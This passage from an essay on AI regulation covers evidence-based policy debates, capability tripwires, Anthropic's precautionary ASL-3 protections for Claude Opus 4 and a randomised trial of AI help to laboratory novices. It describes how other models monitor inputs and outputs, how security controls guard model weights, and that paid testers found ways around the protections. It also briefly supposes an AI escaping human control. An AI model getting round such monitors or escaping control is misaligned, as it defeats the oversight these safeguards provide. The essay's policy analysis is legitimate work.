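The answer Casper and colleagues give is to separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. *Process* regulation limits how they go about it, in the way that rules on nutrition labels do. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce requirements that produce information. They list 15 goals for governments, including:

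- a public institute to study AI risks
- registration of the most advanced systems
- risk assessments by the developer and by independent outsiders
- reports on how people use a system after its release
- prompt reports of serious incidents
- protection for whistleblowers

By their count, the United Kingdom had met only one of the 15 by February 2025, by setting up an institute.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that developers might find the paperwork burdensome, but the biggest companies had already promised to complete some of the most demanding items. The second is that the information might lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

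Their case is convincing for requirements that impose little burden and produce useful information. But they are too quick to call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI. They should compare that burden with how much the paperwork would reduce those dangers, and paperwork that nobody reads would not reduce them at all.

They also invite readers to guess which of several calls for caution came from opponents of AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because a person who honestly thought the evidence was weak would use much the same words, and the comparison includes only industries whose products turned out to be harmful. Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had ties to AI-related companies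 that the article didn't disclose. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't identify them. Readers needed to know about these ties to judge the proposal, although the ties don't show that it was wrong.

#### Where the two sides have moved

The two groups were always closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues had already supported transparency and monitoring. By July 2025 they were closer still. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments aren't "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. He also recommended that governments encourage companies to let outsiders test their models before release,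 and protect researchers who test them in good faith.

The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, proposes *tripwires*, restrictions that governments and companies agree on in advance and apply only if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. For example, before releasing such a model, a developer might have to show that a determined person would reliably fail to get dangerous advice out of it. The restrictions would depend on evidence of what a model can do, so nobody would have to wait for people to be harmed before applying them.

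In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a central goal of policy and recommended resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. Their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the same institute, accepts that precaution can sometimes be right. They ask for a stronger justification the more a measure restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses normal democratic procedures.

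Critics of restrictions on powerful models object mainly that the restrictions wouldn't last. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so keeping a dangerous capability out of reach would require ever stricter controls. They think governments should use those months to protect what an attacker would target and limit access to what an attacker would need. Governments could, for example, help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software and make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders better. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI, so people can support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

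This is Wildavsky's preference for resilience, which works only if people survive the first error. Better software in hospitals is a good defence against criminals, but it is less obvious what would help people recover from an AI system that had escaped human control. The argument about downloadable models also concerns which remedy works, so it would apply even if the danger were fully proven.

### When a developer can't rule out a danger

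A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed it. The AI company Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for models that reached certain thresholds. A model would reach one of these if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

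As Anthropic described the policy at the time, a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The company therefore had to show that a model was not too dangerous for the weaker protections before using only those.

Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to not need stronger protections. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the substitute tasks Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could help with weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections but "could not rule out the need". It therefore applied them as a precaution and said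 it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, had two parts. Other AI models monitored what users typed and what Opus 4 answered, and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the file of numbers that makes up the model, so that nobody could steal it and run it without the monitoring. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

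#### Why the rule did not cause paralysis

Anthropic's rule named a specific harm and set a standard that a model could meet. It therefore avoided the trouble that bare possibility causes for strong precaution, even though the phrase "could not rule out" sounds like an appeal to bare possibility. Sonnet 3.7 had met that standard, and for Opus 4 the company did rule out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4. Neither decision required proof that the model was harmless. The rise in test scores was also a kind of evidence that a story about aliens or a sugar war lacks.

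The precaution was also mild. Customers could still use the model, although the monitoring took some computing power and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. Vetted organisations with a good reason could get exemptions. A fairly small chance of the model helping someone make a biological weapon would be enough to justify such a mild precaution.

A supporter of strong precaution could object that Anthropic released the model while it was still finding out how dangerous it was. The company said its protections would almost certainly be imperfect. A programme that paid outsiders to defeat them had already found a few potentially effective ways around them, which the company said it knew how to fix. Anthropic could withdraw protections that proved unnecessary, but nobody could take back the help a user had already received if they failed.

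The company also wrote the rule, chose the tests and judged the results while it had a product waiting to go on sale. Independent risk assessments, one of the 15 goals Casper and colleagues list, would partly address this conflict of interest.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Written tests and substitute tasks can't show directly whether an AI model helps a beginner do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial's five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

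All participants could use the internet, and the researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the best large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions lacked the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants received safety training but no other help in the laboratory, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

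| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from AI. The groups differed by one person, which could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, and the difference was statistically significant among regular attenders but narrowly missed significance among all participants. With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, however, one significant result isn't very surprising.

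Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that they had not planned in advance. They combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, although they estimated the chance of some benefit at about 86 per cent. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

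#### Why the trial doesn't show safety

The largest public trial of its kind found no significant effect, and a supporter of the demonstrated-danger view could truthfully say so. But the trial had little power to detect an effect in its main result. If AI really doubled the chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 30 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result alone also runs up to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, well above a doubling.

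The participants were also beginners working alone, with eight weeks to learn. The trial can't show what AI would do for a group, someone with years of training, or beginners with more practice at getting useful answers from a chatbot.

#### Why the trial doesn't show danger

The estimate of 1.4 does not prove danger either. Its range includes the possibility of no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis behind it after seeing how few people had finished. Growing cells is also an ordinary laboratory skill, and making and using a weapon requires much more. Even a real improvement might matter little if nearly everyone failed at a later step.

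Some of the details are reassuring. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Similar models do very well on written biology tests, so those scores may exaggerate how much they would help a beginner. The scores that made Anthropic cautious about Opus 4 should therefore be treated with care, but not ignored.

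The trial should make people somewhat less worried that mid-2025 models made an enormous difference to beginners. If AI had made them ten times as likely to finish, about 50 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. Smaller effects remain possible. How much they matter depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much harm a successful attempt would do, and no laboratory trial can measure either.

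#### Evidence about last year's model

The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months later. Developers release new models faster than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends that policymakers consider whether evidence about an AI risk is likely to arrive in time for them to change course, and whether anyone can collect it sooner. Evidence from trials like this one will often arrive too late, because companies will already be deciding whether to release a more capable model.

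If a trial found that an old model gave beginners a great deal of help, that would be strong evidence that its successors would too, since they are likely to be at least as capable. A finding that the old model gave little help would be much weaker evidence that its successors would also give little, because their new abilities might be the ones that help beginners. A developer can therefore more easily use an old trial to justify keeping safeguards than to justify removing them.
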